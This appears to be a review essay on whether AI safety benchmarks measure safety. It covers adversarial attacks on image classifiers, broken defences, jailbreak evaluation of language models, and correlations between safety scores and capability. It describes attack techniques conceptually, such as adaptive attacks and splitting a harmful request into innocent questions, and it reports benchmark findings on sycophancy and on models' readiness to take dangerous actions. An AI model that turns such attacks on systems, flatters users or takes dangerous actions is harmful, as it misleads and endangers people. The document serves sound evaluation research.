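Even if a benchmark draws researchers to a safety problem, their work helps only if the benchmark keeps what mattered in the original problem. The best-documented test of this third premise is research on attacks against image classifiers. About a decade ago, machine learning researchers settled on an imaginary attacker who can change a picture only slightly, and most work since then has assumed the same attacker. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard, count more than 3,000 papers on resistance to attack.

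### Adversarial examples

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that machine learning developed on the assumption that nobody would tamper with a model's inputs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed how much depended on this assumption by making tiny changes to the pixels of photographs that a leading classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier gave the altered photographs different labels, although a person usually couldn't tell them from the originals.

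Small perturbations work because a classifier's error depends on every pixel. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the error. One small change has almost no effect, but thousands that each increase the error can together change the classifier's answer.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. The definition doesn't require the input to be a slightly altered version of an existing image. Researchers added that condition to get a problem they could score.

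### The $\ell_p$-norm threat model

A threat model sets out what a defender assumes an attacker knows, wants and can do. In the standard one for images, the attacker receives a picture $x$ that someone else chose, and may replace it with $x + d$ for any change $d$ that satisfies

$$\|d\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |d_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the change to the $i$-th number in the picture and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. With $p = 2$ this is ordinary distance. As $p$ grows, the largest change counts for more, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest single change. The attacker usually has full access to the model and succeeds if the model gives a wrong label.

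A picture in CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. If the 256 levels of brightness run from 0 to 1, the usual limits are 8/255 (about 0.031) for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. They permit quite different things:

| Change to the picture | $\ell_\infty$ norm (limit 0.031) | $\ell_2$ norm (limit 0.5) |
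|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 2 levels | 0.008, allowed | 0.43, allowed |
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 0.031, allowed | 1.74, forbidden |
| One value moves by 127 levels | 0.498, forbidden | 0.498, allowed |
| The whole picture shifts sideways by one pixel | Usually forbidden | Usually forbidden |

The main defence is adversarial training, which teaches the model on attacked pictures. It looks for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

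$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ measures the error of the model $f_\theta$ when the correct label is $y$. The inner part searches for the most damaging change that the rules permit. In practice, the training program takes a few small steps in the direction that raises the error, and pulls the picture back whenever it strays outside the limit. The outer part then adjusts the model to do better on the altered pictures, and the cycle repeats. All that searching makes training several times more expensive.

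### Why the problem suited a benchmark

Robust accuracy is a single number, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. An undefended model scores about 0%, so there is plenty of room for improvement. A program can check that an attack stayed within the limit, and nobody has to grade the results, because changes that small don't affect a picture's correct label. The permitted changes form an exact mathematical set, so researchers can even prove for some models that no permitted change would alter the answer. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks* attributes the subject's popularity partly to a definition that fits in one short equation and requires no specialist knowledge of the task.

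Goodfellow and the others who popularised small image perturbations meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solution would carry over to harder cases. This is close to the Center for AI Safety's later criteria for a good benchmark.

### What the rules left out

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* whether that hope had come true. Well over fifty recent papers on defences followed the standard rules, and many presented small image changes as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would have any reason to follow those rules. They sorted attackers by how much freedom each attacker had.

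| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with changes nobody can see | None found |
| A given picture with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a person watching | Wearing a disguise to fool face recognition while guards look on |
| Anything that still does its job | Spam and malware |
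| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

Viewers of a pirated match will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. A spammer who puts an advertisement into an image makes the image from scratch, so it has no original to resemble.

The papers most often justified studying small perturbations with the example of a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Either is easier and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Other attackers might rotate a picture or stick a conspicuous patch on it. Both changes usually exceed the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but a person would still recognise what the picture shows.

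They then tried this kind of freedom on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where one adversarially trained model had withstood every attack within the limit it was designed for. They changed only background pixels, leaving the digit legible, and the model's accuracy was 0%. In a cruder test, they drew a line at a random angle across the picture. This required no access to the model's internals and took a median of six tries to produce an error. The model was built to resist only small changes, so it did not fail by its designers' standard. But the results show that a good score under one set of rules may be no evidence of resistance under slightly looser ones.

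An even simpler attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defences often make this easier, because adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points. Many of the matches are approximate, because nobody has published results for undefended versions of some designs.

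Goodfellow disagreed with his co-writers about how much ordinary mistakes matter. In his view, security depends more on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and designers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often they expect an attack. If a share $q$ of the inputs come from attackers who follow the rules, a model's overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,r$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on unaltered pictures and $r$ its robust accuracy. RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model has $a = 93.68\%$ and $r = 73.71\%$, and the undefended model on the same list has 94.78% and 0%. The defended model comes out ahead once attackers supply about 1.5% of the inputs. Against the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, at 99.5%, the threshold would be about 7.3%, assuming that classifier also falls to zero under attack. A system under frequent attack would reach either threshold. But the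 sum gives credit only for attackers who stay inside the limit, and a defended model may do no better than an ordinary one against the rest.

### The defences that broke

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than ordinary accuracy. A tester can measure ordinary accuracy by running the classifier on a set of photographs and counting the correct answers. Robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted change to each photograph, and no one knows an efficient way to compute that for large networks in general. Testers instead search for changes that make the classifier fail. Whenever the search misses one, the model looks safer than it is, so the measured score is only an upper limit on the true one. In most papers, the people who designed the defence also ran the search.

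Some defences raised the score only by making damaging changes harder to find. A designer might add a random step, or one that flattens the signal an attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel. The standard attack then fails, but a different attack can still find the damaging changes. To address this, testers use adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

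*MeanSparse* (2024) presents a defence that discards small variations in the features a network computes. The designers themselves rewrote the standard attack to avoid disturbing the features that the defence altered. The new attack lowered the defended model's accuracy further than the old one had, but a significant part of the defence's improvement remained.

Many defences fared worse. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 that Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye had shown, in three papers by 2018, to be weaker than their designers reported. Researchers responded by making adaptive attacks a normal part of defence papers. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, showed how to circumvent 13 defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, even though their designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Carlini's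 2019 slides, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, list defences by conference and year, many of them marked "broken".

Peer review didn't stop bad evaluations from being published. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, Carlini argues that sound testing takes a security mindset that machine learning researchers seldom learn, and that too few reviewers can tell when it is missing. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between fifty and a hundred papers on defences, so one or two were likely to reach only reviewers without that expertise. Reporting a single number made these papers quick to read and compare, but readers couldn't tell from that number whether the evaluation was sound.

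Some warning signs can be spotted without running a new attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe "hardness inversion", where a model appears to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. An attacker who can see a model's internals can do everything an outsider can, so if the reported accuracy is higher against the insider, the insider's attack must have missed errors it could have found.

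### How RobustBench repaired the score

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and leaves the tester no settings to choose, so a defence's designer can no longer weaken the test by accident. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method keeps 51.31% accuracy under an older 50-step attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

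RobustBench, which began the same year, applies AutoAttack to published models and ranks them. Its organisers accept only defences that give an attacker a usable signal, contain no randomness and don't solve an optimisation problem for each picture, because other defences often score well without being robust. They also invite adaptive attacks and try to list the lowest accuracy that any known attack achieves. An early copy, with entries up to November 2020, lists accuracy under attack below 0.3% for two defences published at major conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020. A model with no defence would score about the same.

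The benchmark became trustworthy partly by narrowing the problem again. Its entry rules mostly exclude defences that depend on randomness, which might work but can't be compared fairly with the others on the leaderboard.

Within those limits, the progress on CIFAR-10 is real. The table gives the leading entry for years in which the record rose, under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255:

| Year | What the leading entry used | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
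|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Extra data and mixed-up training pictures | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | A revised network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | A still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 8 in the next four years. Larger models and more data drove much of the gain, and they also improve general capability, so the score did not isolate progress on defence. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) set that year's record. An attacker can still make its model mislabel about a fifth of the pictures, in addition to the 6% it gets wrong without an attack.

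No model on the list has beaten that record since, and Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model listed was from 2024. He gives 75.28% for a MeanSparse model that RobustBench lists at 73.10%. The organisers' policy of recording the lowest known figure may explain the difference. Scores are much lower on harder datasets. The top models in Bunzel's comparison reach 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is half as large.

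A perfect score may be unattainable. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work suggesting that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures fool people too. The benchmark relies on the assumption that an altered picture keeps its original label, which fails for those pictures because a permitted change has turned one thing into another.

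### Attacks that the training did not foresee

Resistance to small changes only partly carries over to other disturbances. When Croce and colleagues add heavy artificial fog to CIFAR-10 pictures in their introduction to the leaderboard, the standard model classifies 74.4% correctly, while three models with $\ell_\infty$ training get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. They report, though, that adversarial training helps on average over a wider set of disturbances. They also cite research in which it helped models handle unforeseen changes, made them easier to interpret, and helped adapt them to new tasks.

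Rotating or shifting a picture can defeat leading models, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, and changing its hue and saturation can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to below 10% on CIFAR-10. Even switching norms exposes weaknesses. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under three norms and presents the results as evidence that testing under a single norm hides worst-case failures.

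Robust accuracy is a much better predictor of a model's performance on the perturbations its benchmark allows than on other kinds. Gilmer and colleagues explained that the best methods train directly on the quantity the benchmark measures, so they produce models that resist the kind of change they trained on. By Hendrycks and Woodside's standard, that makes the problem a poorer microcosm than ImageNet.

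### What the simple problem was good for

The norm limit still has a logical use. Let $B$ be the set of small changes and $A$ a larger set that a real attacker might use, such as every change that leaves the content recognisable. If $B$ lies inside $A$, then

$$r_A \le r_B$$

because an attacker with more options can't do worse. A model with 20% robust accuracy against small changes therefore has at most 20% against the wider attacker. A low score is bad news for anyone facing that attacker, while a high one is only permission to keep testing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, accordingly call the condition "necessary" but not sufficient.

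Whether that is worth a decade of work depends on the purpose. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) distinguishes between improving a model's general robustness, resisting the worst possible attack, and resisting practical attacks. The norm problem was a reasonable way to study worst cases but a poor substitute for practical attacks.

Researchers also learned how to test a defence from this problem, because it was so simple. When Carlini and his colleagues broke a defence, nobody could dispute the result, because the change was within the limit and the label was wrong. In a problem with vaguer rules, the defence's designer might have argued that the attack was unfair or the output harmless. These exchanges made adaptive attacks a routine expectation and led to checks such as hardness inversion and a leaderboard whose organisers ask people to prove that its numbers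 are too high. The US AI Safety Institute followed the same logic when it tried new attacks in AgentDojo.

Researchers might also have learned this from a realistic problem. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work that built a filter to resist spammers who deliberately misspelled telltale words. Like adversarial training, the filter was not a final answer, but it addressed an attack that people were facing.

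In their 2021 roadmap, Hendrycks, Carlini and two co-writers advised against "focusing too heavily" on any one simplification. They pointed out that malware doesn't have to resemble a harmless program, and that someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. They suggested work on visible attacks, on attacks that the defender doesn't know in advance, and on systems such as cars that can compare several cameras. But the convenience of a ready-made leaderboard makes such advice harder to follow. Of the 186 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench, 98 belong to the single list for CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

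### The same lesson for language models

Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Rando and others. In it, they warn that another decade of work could produce little progress now that the field has turned to language models. They regard the old problem as largely unsolved and the new ones as harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An image classifier clearly fails when it mislabels a picture. Attacks on it need some limit on how much the picture can change, because replacing a cat with a dog would not be an attack. With jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model past its safeguards, failure is harder to identify because "harmful" has no formal definition. A harmful answer is also a failure whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may do. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model.

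Automated attacks are also weaker on text than on images. A program can change a pixel slightly and check whether the error rises, but words change in discrete steps, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Defenders therefore have no equivalent of AutoAttack to give them a dependable estimate of the worst case. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that used the same judge as a filter would automatically get a perfect score. Companies also change their models without notice, so a tester may be unable to repeat last month's result. These problems affect both academic work and the refusal tests that companies use to report safety.

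Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. Another is that preventing jailbreaks could be simpler than defending a classifier, since a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must still label a picture of a cat correctly. Rando and colleagues answer that someone can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but see very little improvement in the worst case.

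They ask researchers to say whether a paper aims at real security or at scientific understanding. A convincing demonstration of harm can justify a security paper even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For papers aimed at understanding, they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix, much as earlier work on images limited the norm of the perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018, when they asked for either a realistic attacker or a reason other than security.

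The advice rests on a claim that people could dispute, which is Rando and colleagues' view that if researchers can't solve carefully limited problems, they have little hope with the broad ones. That holds if the model itself has to withstand every attack, but some systems can tolerate a model that fails. For example, stop signs blow over and go missing without any attacker, so designers have to make a self-driving car safe even when its classifier misses one.

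## Safety scores that track general capability

A language model can score higher on a safety benchmark because it is more capable overall. Suppose a test asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and counts a correct answer as a sign of truthfulness. A larger model trained on more text will usually score higher, even if its developer did nothing to make it more honest. If many safety benchmarks work this way, their scores will rise with capability even without any safety work, which weakens the fourth premise, that a better score means a safer system.

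*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of how closely common safety benchmarks follow general capability, and it came from supporters of the benchmark proposal. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks contributed the idea. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. They think it happens partly by habit, since people tend to label whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and partly because companies want to look responsible and researchers want grants.

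### How the study measured capability

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text. The models were all publicly downloadable and ranged from a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Falcon with 180 billion.

They ran every model on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense. This gave a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. Principal component analysis then found the weights $w_j$ that spread the models out as much as possible along a single line. The capability score of model $i$ is its position on that line:

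$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\, w_j$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score among the chat models, 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model had the lowest, −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

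$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Take five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks:

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | 31 | 70 |
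| B | −1.5 | 38 | 40 |
| C | 0.5 | 45 | 85 |
| D | 1.5 | 43 | 45 |
| E | 3.5 | 60 | 60 |

On the truthfulness test, only C and D are out of order, by one place each. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. On the jailbreak test they add up to 22, so $\rho = 1 - 132/120 = -0.1$. If a company released a more capable model F, it would probably set a record on the truthfulness test, but its capability would not predict its jailbreak score.

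The researchers made the same comparison with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 chat models for which they could estimate it.

### Results by area

To judge whether a correlation was high, Ren and colleagues compared the capability benchmarks with one another. Among chat models, the average correlation was 0.675. They counted anything below 0.4 as low. The chat models gave these results:

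| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| | QuALITY | 0.888 | 0.916 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.499 | −0.316 |
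| | Sycophancy | −0.668 | −0.668 |
| Static robustness | ANLI | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 0.458 | 0.485 |
| Dynamic robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| | Jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | −0.428 | −0.225 |
| | Jailbreaks found by calculation (GCG) | −0.284 | −0.092 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.373 | −0.175 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.285 | 0.028 |
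| | Discrim-Eval | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Weaponization risk (WMDP) | Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| | Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| | Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

"Safetywashing" reports that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated highly with general capability. Sycophancy, a model's habit of repeating the answer its user prefers, got worse as models became more capable. WMDP scores also got worse, because the benchmark tests knowledge useful for building weapons and a model that knows more gets a worse safety score.

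Some of the highest correlations were for benchmarks on which Hendrycks was the lead author, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that image classifiers often mislabel, and scores on it correlated at 0.979 with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

The robustness results were hard to predict. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both try to trick a model, and the argument that resisting trickery is different from being clever applies equally to both, but only ANLI scores tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues examined similar arguments in several areas and concluded that such reasoning is a poor guide to what a benchmark measures. They also called alignment theory, which reasons from distant risks to research problems, counterproductive as a guide to safety research.

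With calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence $c$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Let $p_c$ be the model's accuracy when its confidence is $c$. Then the Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

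Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, so none of its Brier score of 0.24 comes from calibration error. Another model is right 95% of the time but always reports 100% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.05, of which 0.0025 is calibration error. Lower is better, so the overconfident model scores better than the calibrated one. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while the square root of the calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.201.

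### What a correlation can establish

A high correlation between safety scores and general capability has two possible explanations. The benchmark may be a capability test under another name. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the assumption that two tests measure different things because their names differ. But capability may also improve the kind of safety the benchmark measures. A more knowledgeable model repeats fewer myths, so its users are less likely to act on a false answer.

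Ren and colleagues reasonably answer that if greater capability will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers can do more good on problems that will remain. That settles what researchers should work on, but a company choosing a model for a hospital still needs to know which one gives fewer false answers.

For scalable oversight, the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers use the difficult questions in GPQA and QuALITY to test whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. A model's own score on these questions tracks its capability, but it doesn't show whether an oversight method helps people. Ren and colleagues reply that many methods developed on such datasets have in practice been ways to answer more questions correctly.

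A low correlation with capability proves even less. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero with both capability and safety. Models can also get nearly the same scores. MACHIAVELLI scores hardly changed from one model to another, and most models scored close to 100% on MoralChoice, another ethics test. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

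If the 26 chat models were independent, Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.332 would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.64, which extends well past the 0.4 limit. Eight of the models were versions of Qwen 1.5, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The study also can't show what a targeted method could achieve, because it compares models that already exist. Suppose a model's safety score is $S = \beta C + T$, where $C$ is its capability and $T$ is the effect of deliberate safety work, unrelated to $C$. With standard deviations $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_T$, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between $S$ and $C$ is

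$$r = \frac{\beta\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\beta^2\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_T^2}}$$

If $\beta = 1$, $\sigma_C = 3$ and $\sigma_T = 1$, the correlation is 0.95. If the models are closer in capability, with $\sigma_C = 0.5$, it drops to 0.45, even with the same benchmark and safety work. A study that includes both tiny and very large models will therefore tend to find a high correlation. If no developer has yet tried to improve the property, $\sigma_T$ is close to zero and the correlation is close to 1, even if a new method could improve the property a lot.

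In the study, the correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks varied greatly with training, from −0.792 among base models to −0.314 among chat models. A likely reason is that base models have not been trained to refuse, so the more capable ones give more competent harmful answers. Chat training teaches models to refuse, and companies differ in how thoroughly they do it.

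The result for attacks on image classifiers also depends on the choice of models. Resistance to small pixel changes correlated at −0.418 with ImageNet accuracy across 63 models. Researchers had made most of these by training four network designs against attacks of different strengths. Training against stronger attacks usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which probably explains the negative correlation. On the RobustBench leaderboard, however, much of the gain in robust accuracy came from larger networks and more data.

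### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Ren and colleagues checked whether safety benchmarks differ from capability benchmarks, but not whether safety benchmarks agree with one another. Psychologists require both of a new test. For example, a new shyness test should agree with older shyness tests (convergent validity) and agree less with vocabulary tests (discriminant validity).

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability categories and seven safety categories, including refusal, bias and privacy, based on what each benchmark's makers claimed it measured. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four where scores depended on answer format. Then they calculated Spearman correlations between every pair of the remaining 48.

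Capability benchmarks correlated strongly, and a reasoning test correlated with a knowledge test about as closely as with another reasoning test. The average correlation between safety benchmarks in the same group was 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, correlations were often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated qualities.

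Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other kinds of safety, but the average difference was only 0.04, ignoring signs, which is modest support for the 2024 result. BBQ, a test of social bias, is a clearer case. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Ren and colleagues had already found a correlation of 0.768 between capability and scores on the BBQ questions that do contain the answer.

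Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024 to check whether the results were due to older models. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among the older models and 0.38 among the newer ones. BBQ's lean towards reasoning was 0.12 among the older models and 0.18 among the newer ones. The newer group included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, but not the strongest systems of late 2026.

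Across all 53 models, scores on tests of unsafe behaviour, the group that includes WMDP and sycophancy, still had a strong negative correlation with capability. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A very capable model can therefore appear to lack the knowledge WMDP tests because its developer trained it to refuse, and a correlation across earlier models can't predict that kind of targeted change.

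Capability and safety are less closely linked in tests of agents. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how readily models turn to dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general quality and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misaligned behaviour in 21 models, so more capable models tended to behave better. Adding 19 more models weakened the correlation to −0.16. The 2024 coefficients are therefore a poor guide to how the latest agents behave, though the broad pattern still holds for question-and-answer tests.

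Safety tests that correlate weakly with capability don't necessarily measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted statistical models of ability to the results of 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation, and the tests fell into three distinct abilities. One of these, strictness in refusing, was almost unrelated to the ability that TruthfulQA measured. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the 2024 data to examine nine benchmarks with low or negative correlations with capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of these barely correlated with one another. Averaging such tests into one safety score can hide these differences. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models' rankings on an average of fixed safety tests were almost unrelated to their rankings on a test that generates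 new attacks, with a correlation of −0.044.

### Reporting safety net of capability

Ren and colleagues recommend that makers of safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's correlation with capability and try to design benchmarks where that correlation is low. They also want developers to claim better safety only when they have improved it by more than capability gains alone would have.

One way to calculate this is to fit a line through the models' scores and see how far each model lies from it. In the invented example, the line for the truthfulness test is

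$$\hat{S} = 43.4 + 3.5\,C$$

Model D has a capability score of 1.5, so the line predicts a truthfulness score of about 48.7. D's actual score is 43, which is 5.7 points lower. Model A scores 31, which is 1.7 points above its predicted 29.3. After adjusting for capability, A does better than D. A is therefore the better model to study for training methods that improve truthfulness, but D is still the better choice for someone who wants true answers.

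The same line can be used to assess a new method. If the method raises a model's truthfulness score by 6 points and its capability score by 1, the line predicts a gain of about 3.5 points from capability, which leaves a net gain of 2.5. That remainder also includes noise and whatever the capability score failed to measure. And if capability does make a system more truthful, subtracting its effect removes a real improvement in safety.

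An experiment can separate safety from capability more directly. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares a safe model with a copy whose refusals have been removed, and a small model with a larger one. Some of its ratings change mainly when the refusals are removed, and others mainly with model size. The experimenters know which model has lost its safeguards, so they don't have to infer the effect of safety training from differences between companies' models. But the method covers only the kind of safety they removed.

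Ren and colleagues doubt that reporting rules will be enough. Early research on image corruptions such as fog and noise used measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers went back to measures that did not. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark, as calibration error does by leaving out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy.

Researchers have partly adopted this remedy. SafeBench required entrants in 2024 to separate safety from capabilities, and *PropensityBench* reports its own correlation with capability. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) applies a similar argument to models trained further after release. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the main capability component from every benchmark but leave that to future work.

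Companies have been slower to change what they report. In 2024 Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting accuracy on the easier BBQ questions as a safety result. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the release reports for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

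## Safety scores that improve while the hazard remains

A safety score can rise for reasons unrelated to general capability and still leave people no safer. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse 99 of the 100 dangerous requests on a test, up from 80. The fourth premise, that a better score means a safer system, holds only if the chatbot also refuses the dangerous requests that real users send, and if refusing them prevents harm. The premise can fail because people find phrasings the test lacks, the test covers only part of the hazard, the program that grades the answers makes mistakes, or the test averages behaviours that don't improve together.

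### From a failure rate to an estimate of harm

Engineers who assess aircraft or nuclear plants estimate how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 210 safety benchmarks with that practice. It defines safety broadly, to include bias and privacy.

| What the benchmarks do | Number | Share |
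|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Test only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Reduce safety mainly or wholly to pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Use single, isolated exchanges with the model | 143 | 68% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish degrees of harm | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those degrees | 14 | 7% |

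Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can write a test item for a danger that nobody has imagined. But researchers can search for dangers, and another 33 benchmarks look for new forms of a known risk. Yu and colleagues classed two benchmarks as able to find risks that nobody had anticipated. One of those two used a language model to write its test questions. The review counts obscure and famous benchmarks equally, so it describes what researchers build, not what companies rely on.

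To connect a score with harm, Yu and colleagues multiply three quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = B \times C \times S$$

Here $B$ is the failure rate on the benchmark, $C$ is how often the situation arises in use, and $S$ is the damage each time. Most benchmarks report only $B$. Yu and colleagues first leave out $S$ and multiply each model's failure rate on AIR 2024, a benchmark of refusals, by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. For the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, this gives:

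| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Hate and toxicity | 68.2% | 0.14% | 45 |
| Violence and extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | 404 |
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | 2,965 |

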